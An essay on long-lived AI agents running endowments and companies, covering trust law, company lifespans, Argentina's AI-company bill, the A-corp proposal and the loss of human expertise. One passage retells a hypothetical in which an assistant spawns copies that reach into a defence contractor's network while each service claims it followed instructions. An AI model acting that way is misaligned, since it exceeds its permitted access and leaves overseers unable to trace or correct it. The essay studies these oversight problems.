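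Hu and Long call trust in the living a "safety valve", because trustees, courts and friends like Brod adapted old instructions to new circumstances. An AI executor could remove this flexibility. An agent built to be faithful might lack the motives that led a waqf manager to exploit ambiguous wording, such as wanting to repair a roof or please his neighbours. It would also never retire and leave the job to someone with different ideas.

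The effect of the instructions could still change without anyone deciding to change it. If a will tells an agent to help "the deserving poor", each new model may interpret the phrase differently. The company that trains the model would then influence how the dead person's money is spent, without having the duties of a trustee. Hu and Long list this kind of drift as an unsolved problem.

AI agents could also make strict instructions less necessary. The founders Kuran describes restricted their managers partly to prevent theft. If founders could trust an agent not to steal, they could give it a broad purpose and let it choose the means. They might not do so, because the same technology makes even the narrowest instructions easier to enforce.

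### When lasting instructions are worth keeping

Some projects need to continue after their founders die. A wood that takes 300 years to mature needs protection from every generation of owners, because one sale to a developer can destroy it. A fund that pays to treat polluted water from a closed mine should last as long as the pollution. Donors may also give less if they expect their successors to redirect the gift. In late eighteenth-century Istanbul, a city of about 700,000, endowed kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day. Kuran thinks founders supplied such services partly because rulers respected the endowments.

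One argument against long-lived endowments is that their founders cannot foresee what later generations will need. The craftsmen the Boston fund was meant to help disappeared within a century, and an AI agent in 2026 would have no better idea of what people will need in 2226. Even a well-run charity can do harm by holding money that more urgent causes need. Some critics, including Thomas Jefferson, have also denied that the dead have any right to bind the living.

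These arguments conflict less if founders specify results instead of methods. Clean water below the mine will still be worth having in 200 years, and engineers can test for it, but an instruction to use a certain filter will soon be outdated. Family trusts are harder to defend on these grounds, because the public gains little from protecting a fortune from the heirs' creditors, spouses and poor judgment.

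### Ways to end an old instruction

Courts in England and the United States can redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or pointless. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Judges use it cautiously. In 1960 the Massachusetts court refused to end Franklin's trust early, although Boston had made no loans to craftsmen for more than 70 years. The court's reason was that Franklin had also wanted to make a gift to the public after two centuries. In 1978 the court told the state legislature that the legislature could not constitutionally redirect the money itself.

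Courts also have to wait for someone to bring a case. Human trustees often bring one when their instructions become absurd, but an AI agent might carry out absurd instructions for centuries without going to court. A law that allowed AI agents to run endowments could therefore require a public official to review each endowment's purpose every 25 years or so, even if no one had asked for a review.

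Compulsory spending can bring an endowment to an end without a judge, but only if the required rate exceeds the return. US private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which a foundation that earns 7% can do forever. If an endowment earns 4% and must spend 7%, it halves about every 23 years, and about 1% of it remains after 150 years. Hu and Long's agent follows the opposite rule and spends no more than it earns. A law that forced endowments to spend more than they earn would suit a fund for a soup kitchen better than a fund for a mine that will leak for 500 years, so it would need exceptions.

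A living person could also have the right to end the arrangement. English law came to allow this through a legal fiction. An heir to entailed land could not sell it, but from the fifteenth century he could arrange for a friend to sue him for the land and win. The friend then returned the land free of the entail. This staged lawsuit was called a common recovery. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, presents such devices as earlier solutions to the problem that perpetual trusts have revived.

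Landed families responded with strict settlements, which gave the father the land for life and entailed it on his eldest son. When the son came of age, the two could break the entail together. Many fathers and sons instead settled the land for another generation, often because the son needed an allowance that his father would pay only if he agreed. This could keep land in a family for centuries, but each generation had to consent.

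For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a person who can cancel its credentials and take over the property. Descendants would have a motive to end a family trust and share out the money. That may be acceptable for a private fortune but not for a charity, where a public official would be a better choice. The founder should not be able to name a second AI agent to the role, because the two could keep approving each other indefinitely.

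The right to end the arrangement would also need to be enforceable against an agent that runs on a blockchain and that no court can switch off. Medieval lords could not shut down a monastery, but they could seize its land. Courts could refuse to recognise the agent's claim to land, company shares or a bank account, leaving it with only its cryptocurrency and whatever that could buy.

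## Companies, which have no natural lifespan

People need careful legal planning to control property after they die, but an ordinary company can own property forever. It can sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name, and the law sets no age at which it must stop. Some companies are richer than many countries. Yet people work for them, buy from them and sue them without worrying much that companies need not die. Anyone who fears AI agents because they need not die has to explain why societies have coped with companies.

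Part of the explanation is that most companies don't last long. The people inside them also retire, die and fall out with one another, which would matter less if AI agents were in charge.

### Why early companies had end dates

At common law, a business partnership ended when a partner died, and the survivors had to settle with the heirs. This made partnerships poorly suited to building a canal or a bridge that might take fifty years to pay for itself. A corporation avoids the problem through perpetual succession, so it remains the same legal person, with the same property and debts, however often its members change. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called a corporation "a person that never dies" and compared it to the Thames, which is still the same river although its water is always changing.

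For a long time, governments attached conditions to the companies they created. They granted charters one at a time, often with a monopoly or some other privilege that they did not want to give away permanently. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia for 15 years. From 1793 Parliament renewed the company's rights for 20 years at a time and used the renewals to reduce them. It ended the monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped the company from trading at all in 1833.

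American lawmakers did much the same. In 1791 Congress gave the first Bank of the United States a 20-year charter, which it let lapse in 1811. That year New York began letting manufacturers incorporate without a special act, but also for only 20 years. End dates became more useful after 1819, when the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about Dartmouth College that a charter was a contract. A state could no longer rewrite a charter unless it had reserved the right to.

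The limits disappeared gradually as incorporation became a formality open to anyone and no longer brought a monopoly. Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are registered, now gives a company perpetual existence unless its charter sets an end date.

### Half of listed companies disappear within about ten years

Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies that were publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. Many were still trading in 2009, so the researchers used survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The companies' half-life was about ten years in every business sector. The risk of disappearing stayed roughly constant with age, so a company listed for fifty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five.

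With a constant risk, the share of companies that survive for t years is

S(t) = 2^(−t/10)

A listed company has about a 7% chance of disappearing each year, roughly the same as an American man's chance of dying in his early eighties, but the company's risk does not rise as it gets older. At that rate, of 1,000 listed companies, about 500 would remain after ten years, 31 after fifty and one after a hundred.

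Many of these deaths are less final than a human one. Geoffrey West, one of Daepp's co-authors, reports in his book *Scale* (2017) that about 45% of the companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, while about 9% had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. After a takeover, the factories and most of the staff may carry on under a new owner. Unlike inheritance, which divides a fortune, a takeover combines two.

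Still, the study supports the view that immortal owners are manageable. If founders' deaths ended many listed companies, the risk of disappearing should rise a few decades after listing, and it does not. Companies would therefore probably keep disappearing at about the present rate if their managers never died. This may not hold for small family firms, which often depend on one person and are not covered by the study.

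### What would still limit a company run by AI agents

Competition usually ends a company through bankruptcy or a takeover. Charles II chartered the Hudson's Bay Company in 1670, and it closed its last department stores in June 2025, unable to pay its debts. Governments also end companies directly. Delaware cancels the charter of a company that fails to pay its annual tax for a year, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil.

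New people can also take charge of a company and change its course without the company failing. Nokia started as a Finnish paper mill in 1865 and later made rubber boots and cables. A new chief executive took over in 1992 and concentrated the business on telephones. Shareholders change too, as they sell their shares or leave them to their children.

| Limit on the company | What happens if AI agents manage it |
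|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Creditors can still close the company if they can find its assets |
| Takeover | A buyer still needs shareholders who are able to sell |
| Competition | Rivals offer less of an alternative if they use the same model |
| Dissolution by the state | Officials need to know which company to act against and how to cut off its money and computers |
| Managers retire and die | This limit disappears |
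| Shareholders die | This limit remains only if people own the shares |

AI-run companies might also go bankrupt less often. A human company in trouble has to keep paying wages or lose its staff. An AI-run company with few debts could stop most of its agents, store their memory cheaply and wait for better times. If this and other advantages reduced the yearly risk of a company disappearing from 7% to 1%, the number of companies out of 1,000 that survive a century would rise from about one to about 366. Nobody knows whether such a reduction is realistic, since there is no long record of companies run this way.

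Takeovers depend most on the details of company law. A buyer takes over a company by acquiring enough shares to replace the board. A company without shareholders has no shares to buy and nobody to demand dividends, so it could keep all its profits and never change hands. It would resemble an endowment that runs a business.

### Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations"

Argentina's government has proposed a law that would allow companies run by AI agents or robots. It sent the bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, as part of a replacement for the companies law of 1972. These companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make some or all of their decisions through rules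 written in software and recorded on a blockchain.

According to legal analyses that Stanciuc cites, even the most autonomous form of company in the original bill needed a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needed a human promoter, who would set the company up and have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Neither had to run the company, and the promoter's liability, as described, did not cover what the company did years later. That may be why iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the bill named no human responsible for decisions made by AI.

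President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it days later. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) reports Harari's warning that making AI systems legal persons would give them a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In the Senate, critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The minister behind the bill, Federico Sturzenegger, replied that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE in September described a "laboratory of artificial impunity", as ABC Color put it in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

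By then the government had already made a concession. On August 19 Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need somebody responsible for it. She promised control that was "concrete, physical, human", but she also suggested that the board would only need to include one *persona jurídica* competent to control automated systems (iProfesional reports both remarks). A *persona jurídica* is a legal person, which can be another company. If the final text allows that, an automated company could have another company as its only director, with no human on the board. British law prevents this by requiring at least one human director, and Delaware requires all directors to be human.

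At the end of August, the bill's supporters were still negotiating changes to win votes, according to Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026). Congress is unlikely to pass it this year. Milei called an extraordinary session for December, in which Congress can deal only with what the president puts on the agenda. The companies bill is not among the eleven items listed in Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026), though he can still add it.

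### Which agent did it?

Making a company liable for its agents' actions, as Argentina's bill does, helps a victim only if someone can work out whose agents did the damage. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this will be very hard, and they illustrate the difficulty in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030.

A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send cheap agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his house has been using a defence contractor's network. When he asks what happened, every service involved says it stayed within its instructions. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the agent that approved the connection.

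The story could contain one AI actor, eighteen or several dozen, depending on how one counts, whereas the number of people in a human conspiracy is not in doubt. Copies of a model start out identical and then diverge as they do different work. Agents built on different companies' models may act together so closely that it makes sense to count them as one.

Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. "Thin" identification connects each action to a person who might be answerable for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out the agents themselves, as lasting units with consistent goals. They want the second as well because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and sometimes pursue goals that their users never chose. The law might then have to deter the agent directly, for example by taking away resources that it needs. That works only if the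 penalty reaches the right agent. In their blog post they put it bluntly: "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." (Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

The difficulty arises, as it does with term limits, because an AI agent's instances and the role they serve can last for very different lengths of time. An instance may vanish before anyone can investigate or punish it, while the role continues for decades and the agent filling it becomes hard to replace.

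### A company owned by people and run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. It would work as follows:

1. People own the company, and the law requires them to disclose who they are. A public register records every change of owner.
2. The state issues the company a digital certificate. Without it, nothing that an agent does counts in law as an act of the company.
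3. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to buy supplies up to a certain amount.
4. The company holds the money and computing power that its agents use, so a court can fine it or seize what it owns.

The disclosed owner solves the problem of thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on agents' need for resources, above all computing power, whatever their goals. A manager that shares its certificate with an unreliable agent could lose those resources to theft or a fine, so it has good reason to check other agents carefully and to give wide powers only to those that share its goals. Companies whose managers do this badly will run out of money and "die", as the article puts it. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and a court can treat them that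 way.

Argentina's bill includes almost none of these measures. Its Article 14 requires an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and put "Automatizada" in its name, but the bill provides no certificates, no register of the kind Arbel and colleagues want and no disclosure of the real owners. They call this "a label, not a leash." They reply to Harari that AI agents will enter the economy in any case, and that it is better for them to do so under names and with assets that the law can reach. This is a good answer to the problem of impunity but a weaker one to the fear of concentrated power, because a properly registered company can still grow until it owns a great deal.

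Control over these companies also depends on how far the state controls computing power. A court can order a data centre in its own country to stop serving a company, but it may have little influence over one abroad. An agent that could earn money and rent computers outside the system would have less reason to stay inside an A-corp.

### Would A-corps bring in new managers?

Some A-corps would fail, which would create some turnover, but the failures would be companies that waste money or whose agents work against each other. A well-run company could still pursue the same aims for a century. The proposal may even favour such companies, because it is meant to produce lasting entities with stable goals that courts can recognise.

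Succession inside an A-corp would be unusually conservative for the same reason. Human managers also like to promote people who agree with them, but they judge candidates imperfectly and cannot correct a mistake once they have retired or died. An AI manager could test a candidate in thousands of simulated decisions before handing over any authority, then stay on to supervise it. Because the incumbent would select for similarity, Jones and Olken's ρ, which measures how similar one office-holder is to the next, would be high. Under this kind of succession, Nokia might have kept making boots instead of moving into phones.

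Even if a company failed, little might change. British courts can ban an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years. The equivalent for an A-corp would be to cancel its certificate, but the owner could start another company with the same agent. Different owners could also keep choosing the same popular model. A market could then lose half its companies every ten years while one AI supplier's models kept making most of the decisions. A ban would have to cover any later company that used the same memory and instructions, which raises the identification problem again.

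The human owners are the most promising source of change. An owner who can withdraw the certificate can also appoint a different manager, and when the owner dies, the heirs can do the same. Heirs to a profitable business will often leave things as they are, as many shareholders do now, but at least the AI manager cannot choose the heirs.

However, disclosing the owners does not guarantee that they have this power. If a perpetual trust held the shares, the register could correctly name forty beneficiaries who had no right to dismiss the manager. A stricter version of the A-corp would also have to name at least one living person who can withdraw the certificate, and the company would lose its right to trade if that person died and nobody replaced them.

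## Jobs opened by retirement and death

When a manager retires or dies, several people usually benefit. If a finance director retires, her deputy may take her job and an accountant may take the deputy's, and the company then hires a graduate to replace the accountant. The sociologist Harrison White called this a vacancy chain, an idea he developed from the careers of American clergy. He tracked the vacancy rather than the people. The vacancy moves down a step each time somebody moves up, until a newcomer takes the last post or the organisation abolishes it.

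If an AI agent takes over the finance director's job and never leaves, the next chain doesn't start, and the company has less reason to prepare anyone for the job.

### A four-level organisation

Suppose an organisation has a director, three heads of department, 12 senior staff and 48 juniors. It hires only juniors and fills every other post by promoting someone from the level below. If the director leaves, a head becomes director, a senior becomes a head, a junior becomes a senior, and an outsider gets a junior job. The director's departure therefore leads to three promotions and a hire, while a junior's leads only to a hire.

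Suppose also that everyone has a 1-in-16 chance of leaving each year, through death, retirement or a job elsewhere. The number of openings at each level is then the total posts at that level and above, divided by 16. The last column shows what happens if everyone above the junior level becomes half as likely to leave.

| Level | Posts | Openings per year | Openings per year if those above junior level leave half as often |
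|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Heads | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Seniors | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Juniors | 48 | 4 | 3.5 |

Promotions fall by half, but hiring falls by only an eighth, because most openings for juniors come from other juniors leaving. Slower departures at the top therefore do more harm to existing staff than to applicants.

The effect of a persistent AI agent depends on which post it takes. If it becomes director, the heads lose the only promotion open to them, but juniors are barely affected, since the number of senior posts that open every 16 years falls only from 16 to 15. If agents take all 12 senior posts, juniors have no senior posts to move into. The organisation also has no human seniors to promote when a head leaves, so it must recruit from outside, promote a junior who has never done senior work, or appoint another agent. If agents take the junior posts,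 the upper levels are unaffected until the seniors start to leave.

### When older workers stay longer

Nobody has yet measured how other workers' careers change when an AI agent holds a position permanently. But governments have sometimes made older workers stay in their jobs longer, and economists have studied the effect on their colleagues.

In December 2011 Italy's government raised the pension age, and the new rules took effect 26 days after it presented them to parliament. Similar workers had to wait very different lengths of time to retire. Among men who had worked without a break since age 23, those born in 1951 could still retire under the old rules, while those born in 1952 had to wait another four years and seven months. Similar firms therefore saw their workers' retirements delayed by very different amounts, mostly by chance.

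Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues (2021), in *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets*, studied the reform's effects in private firms with 10 to 200 workers. For each extra year that a firm's soon-to-retire workers had to wait, on average, to retire, their younger colleagues' yearly wage growth fell by 2.5% relative to its level before the reform. Younger workers lost up to €718 over four years. Workers aged 55 or over who were not yet close to retirement lost up to €2,951, perhaps because firms often promote by seniority and they were next in line.

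Promotions slowed only when the older workers who stayed on held higher-level jobs, as expected in a vacancy chain. The effect also depended heavily on whether the firm was growing. In the slowest-growing third of firms, all of which were shrinking, each year of delay cut wage growth by 8%. In the fastest-growing third, it made almost no difference. Bianchi and colleagues also found some evidence that firms had less money for raises because they had to keep paying older workers, but this doesn't easily explain the whole pattern.

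The effect was similar in Germany when it raised the early retirement age for women by at least three years. Badalyan found in *Crowded Career Ladders?* that firms then promoted fewer younger colleagues and hired fewer people from outside. Middle-aged workers ranked just below the older women lost the most.

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. Ashenfelter and Card, in *Did the elimination of mandatory retirement affect faculty retirement?*, found that after this age limit ended, the retirement rates of 70- and 71-year-olds fell by two-thirds, to about the same as for 69-year-olds. Retirement before 70 did not change. The old rule had evidently forced out many professors who would otherwise have stayed.

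A department with 35 permanent posts that appoints everyone at 35 will have one opening a year if they all retire at 70, and seven every eight years if they all stay until 75. That delay is modest compared with the effect of an AI agent that stays indefinitely. The Italian figures can't simply be scaled up to that case, because a firm that expects a post to open in two years will wait, but may reorganise its whole career ladder if it expects the post never to open.

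### The number of jobs is not fixed

Economists commonly object to the idea that older workers take jobs from the young, because the number of jobs in an economy isn't fixed. People who stay in work keep earning and spending, which creates work for others, and a growing workforce gives employers a reason to expand. A firm with a talented junior can create another senior post, and if it doesn't, the junior can move to a firm that will.

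That is a good objection to forcing people out of work to reduce unemployment, but it applies less well within one organisation. A hospital needs only one head of surgery, and if it appointed a second, it would be paying two people to share the same work. Moving elsewhere also has drawbacks, since part of what a person knows is useful only to their present employer, and a new employer may start them in a lower position. In Italy, younger workers whose promotion was held up did not respond by leaving. Their firms responded by laying off more people and hiring fewer.

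Growth opened up posts in the Italian firms, and AI could make many firms grow. But growth helps human careers only if people get the new posts. An older worker who stays on fills one job, whereas a company that is pleased with an AI agent can run another instance of it in each new senior post it creates. The economy could still create plenty of work for people, though not necessarily work that leads to senior positions.

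### Why organisations train successors

An organisation whose senior people will leave has to train their replacements. Much of what senior people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully write it down. A junior banker learns to spot figures that look wrong by preparing many sets of accounts beside someone who already can. Juniors accept long hours and modest pay partly in exchange for this training.

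Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, built an economic model of what happens when machines do juniors' work. In the 2026 revision, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so each expert who is producing needs N − I novices. A novice learns everything the expert knows and has the expert's level of skill in the next period.

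There are not enough novices for every expert. The least skilled experts get none, so their methods die with them, while each of the better experts passes on their skill to more than one person. The average therefore rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output grows each period by the factor

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. If machines take over more tasks, N − I falls, and growth slows permanently.

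In the illustrative example Ide graphs, θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the work better and the freed novices allow more experts to produce. But growth per period drops from about 30% to about 10%. After three periods, output is back to where it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower.

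In this example, the best experts need fewer novices, so more novices go to weaker experts, learn less and later teach less. Every novice still has a job, so statistics on the number of entry-level jobs would not show the problem.

The best experts have no reason to keep training novices once a machine does the work better than an unpaid novice. A novice would gladly pay to learn from one of these experts, but has no savings, and a bank can't repossess a skill. The most a novice can offer is to work for nothing. The expert therefore prefers the machine, even if the training was worth more to the novice, and to the novice's own future trainees, than the machine saves.

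The 2025 version of the model included rough estimates for the United States, assuming that the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year and that about two-thirds of that growth comes from people passing on tacit knowledge.

| Share of entry-level tasks automated | Fall in yearly growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.7% to 1.2% higher | 3.3% to 3.8% lower |
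| 30% | 0.35 percentage points | 7% to 11.7% higher | 16.3% to 19.8% lower |

These figures leave out any new kinds of junior work and any increase in innovation from AI, and they do not appear in the main text of the revised version. In the revision, automation can also help if it saves experts enough time, because the best experts can then take on more projects and train more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm.

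A larger doubt is whether machines will keep doing only routine tasks. Ide accepts that AI may come to apply tacit knowledge itself. A shortage of human experts then need not reduce output, and the forecast for the next century could be quite wrong. The shortage would still matter, because few people could judge the machines' work or take it over.

### Are companies hiring fewer beginners because of AI?

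The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations held steady.

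*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) extended the same economists' data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest, leaving the exposed group about 19% behind. A year earlier, the gap on the same measure was 15%. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed.

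The job market worsened for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and improved for experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Employers who want more of that practical knowledge will eventually need people who have had the chance to gain it.

But it is not clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against high rates as the explanation, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. However, it shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

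Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found in US government data that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to that of older workers and other industries. Using the same classification of industries, they found falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. These earlier falls are a reason for caution about attributing the latest one to AI. In those recessions, though, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too, which does not seem to have happened this time.

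Other studies disagree even about whether beginners have done worse than everyone else. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Iscenko and Millet found US advertisements for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. A study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues found no significantly larger fall in junior vacancies. Studies that look at which firms adopted AI are also divided. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at American adopters fell by 9% relative to other firms, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no such decline for young workers in Denmark. Another study linked the use of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

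In South Korea, large companies used to recruit new software engineers in yearly cohorts. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that the leading technology companies have stopped and now hire experienced people as they need them. Only 4.4% of advertised IT jobs were for beginners. According to the study, AI's role in this change is hard to establish.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, and by more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany then asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, which involved standardised tasks for some managers and tasks requiring judgement for others. Managers who considered the tasks requiring judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner,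 by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

These studies give fairly strong evidence that young Americans have found it harder to get into exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. The effect on the supply of future experts depends heavily on how long this lasts. After a recession, firms usually start hiring beginners again and miss only a few cohorts. If AI agents have taken over the beginners' work, firms may have no beginner jobs left to fill.

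### How the ability to take work back disappears

Suppose the director of the four-level organisation decides to fill each post a senior leaves with an AI agent. The organisation dismisses nobody, and the agents do the work well and cheaply. If each human senior has a 1-in-16 chance of leaving each year, six of the 12 remain after about 11 years and three after about 21. Promotions to head make the number fall faster.

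No junior becomes a senior during this time. The organisation has no reason to pay to train juniors for senior posts it doesn't intend to fill, and ambitious juniors have no reason to accept low pay in exchange for such training. Some leave, and the organisation gives their tasks to agents as well. If a head retires after the human seniors have gone, a junior who has never done senior work may have to take over. She can check that the agents finish on time, but she can't judge whether a difficult decision was right.

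A board whose only tax specialist is 63 will ask who comes next, because human experts retire. A persistent AI agent has no retirement date, so as long as its results look good, saving money on training successors looks sensible every year.

The problem appears only when something goes wrong with the agent or its supplier raises the price. If it takes ten years to train a senior, the organisation can't respond quickly by hiring juniors. If the supplier withdraws the model, a few months' notice is far too short to train a replacement. A successor model will usually take over without trouble, but the organisation has to accept whatever it does, because nobody there can tell whether it is doing the job worse.

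Some lost skills are not worth saving. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors could, but they do not need to, because a different program can check the total. A second AI system could check some senior work too. Losing a skill is more serious when the work requires judgement and the checking system may make the same mistakes as the first. Tasks that require judgement are also the ones for which the German managers wanted more human oversight, and people usually learn to oversee such tasks by doing them.

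### Keeping people able to do the work

An organisation could reserve some posts for people in training, even where an agent would be cheaper. The number may be small. If the organisation wants three people who can do senior work, and each stays for 16 years on average, it needs a new one about every five years. If training takes eight years and half the trainees leave before finishing, it needs about three trainees at a time.

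The organisation may still be reluctant to pay for them, because a competitor can hire them as soon as they finish. Ide suggests public subsidies for junior posts that give access to good mentors, support for apprenticeships or programmes like medical residencies, and taxes or limits on some uses of entry-level automation. The United States already pays hospitals to train junior doctors, largely through Medicare, its health insurance for older people. A subsidy based only on the number of juniors a firm employs could fail to address what matters most in Ide's model, which is whom they learn from. A tax would also be hard to target, since the same tool may remove a tedious task in one firm and the best training in another.

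Trained people also forget, so they need to do the work regularly without the agent. The US aviation regulator encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand for this reason. For one week every three months, a claims department might have people decide a sample of cases on their own, including hard ones, before they see what the agent would have done. Where a mistake could hurt someone, the agent's decision could stand while the person works on the same case. People may take this exercise less seriously than real decisions, but it would at least show whether their judgement was getting worse.

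Neither measure shows whether people could run the whole operation. To test that, an organisation would need a compulsory handover exercise, suspending the agent's credentials for a fixed period while staff do the entire job from the records they have. US bank regulators have long advised banks, similarly, to make employees in sensitive positions take two consecutive weeks away each year, partly because fraud often comes to light when somebody else does the job. With an AI agent, the exercise would also reveal missing passwords, undocumented decisions and tasks that nobody remembers how to do.

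The people who run the exercise should not work for the agent's supplier, and an organisation that fails it should face consequences, such as having to train more people before the agent takes on anything else. The exercise would be expensive, and a hospital or power company would have to run it one function at a time. Handing the job to a rival company's model would be cheaper, but would only show that the organisation can change suppliers.

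If the agent holds a senior post, a handover exercise also opens a vacancy for a few weeks. Someone from the level below can fill it, and a junior can cover that person's job, creating a short vacancy chain. Each would get some practice at the next job up, but not a permanent promotion.

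## What organisations lose and gain when people leave

Even an organisation that trains successors loses some of what its veterans knew, because people can't pass on a detail if they don't realise it matters. The United States ran into this problem after 2000, when it decided to resume making Fogbank, a material of secret composition used in some American nuclear warheads. The plant that made it in the 1980s had closed, and only a small pilot plant was left.

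### The material that came out too pure

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, a material used in some of them. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Engineers reconstructed the process from old records. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, based on an article from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design the weapons, says the new Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warheads needed an impurity in the original to work as intended. The engineers had to change the process to keep that impurity in.

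NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. It spent $69 million on the problem: $22 million to fix production, $23 million on an alternative material, and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant ready.

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said only that retirements had complicated building a new production line. GAO also blamed poor management. The new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay, and NNSA put off work on the alternative material until 2007. Better planning might have contained the risk created by the departures.

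Better records would also have helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still relies on documents from Rocky Flats, a closed plant whose staff made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and wrote down every process in detail. But people can only record what matters if they recognise it, and the Fogbank records evidently didn't make clear how important the impurity was.

A persistent AI agent in charge of the original plant could have kept measurements from every batch and compared them with the new ones. But an organisation that nobody leaves also keeps its mistakes.

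### March's model of organisational learning

The organisation theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simple simulation to show how departures can help. It works as follows:

1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1, chosen at random.
2. The organisation has 50 members. Each starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion.
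3. The organisation also has a code, which stands for its rules, manuals and customs. The code starts with no opinion about anything.
4. In each period, if the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
5. The code learns only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of them disagree with the code about a fact than agree with it, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

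Suppose seven members are right about more facts than the code is, and five of them disagree with it about a particular fact. Then k is 5 − 2 = 3, and if p₂ is 0.5, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Members copy beliefs from the code, and the code copies them from the best-informed members, so both pick up errors along with the truth. If nobody leaves, everyone eventually holds the same beliefs as the code, and learning stops whether or not those beliefs are correct. The organisation ends up knowing more if members adopt the code's beliefs slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it.

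This uniformity does the most damage when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. If an organisation's beliefs were all correct at the start and then never changed, the share still correct after t periods would be

½ × (1 + 0.96^t)

That is 72% after 20 periods, 56% after 50 and 51% after 100, which is barely better than guessing. In March's simulations, the code's knowledge improves at first, then falls to the level of guessing and stays near it.

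He then gave each member a 10% chance of leaving in every period and replaced those who left with people whose beliefs were random. The code now stayed moderately accurate for as long as the simulation ran. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because a few happened to be right where the code was wrong, and the code could learn from them before they conformed.

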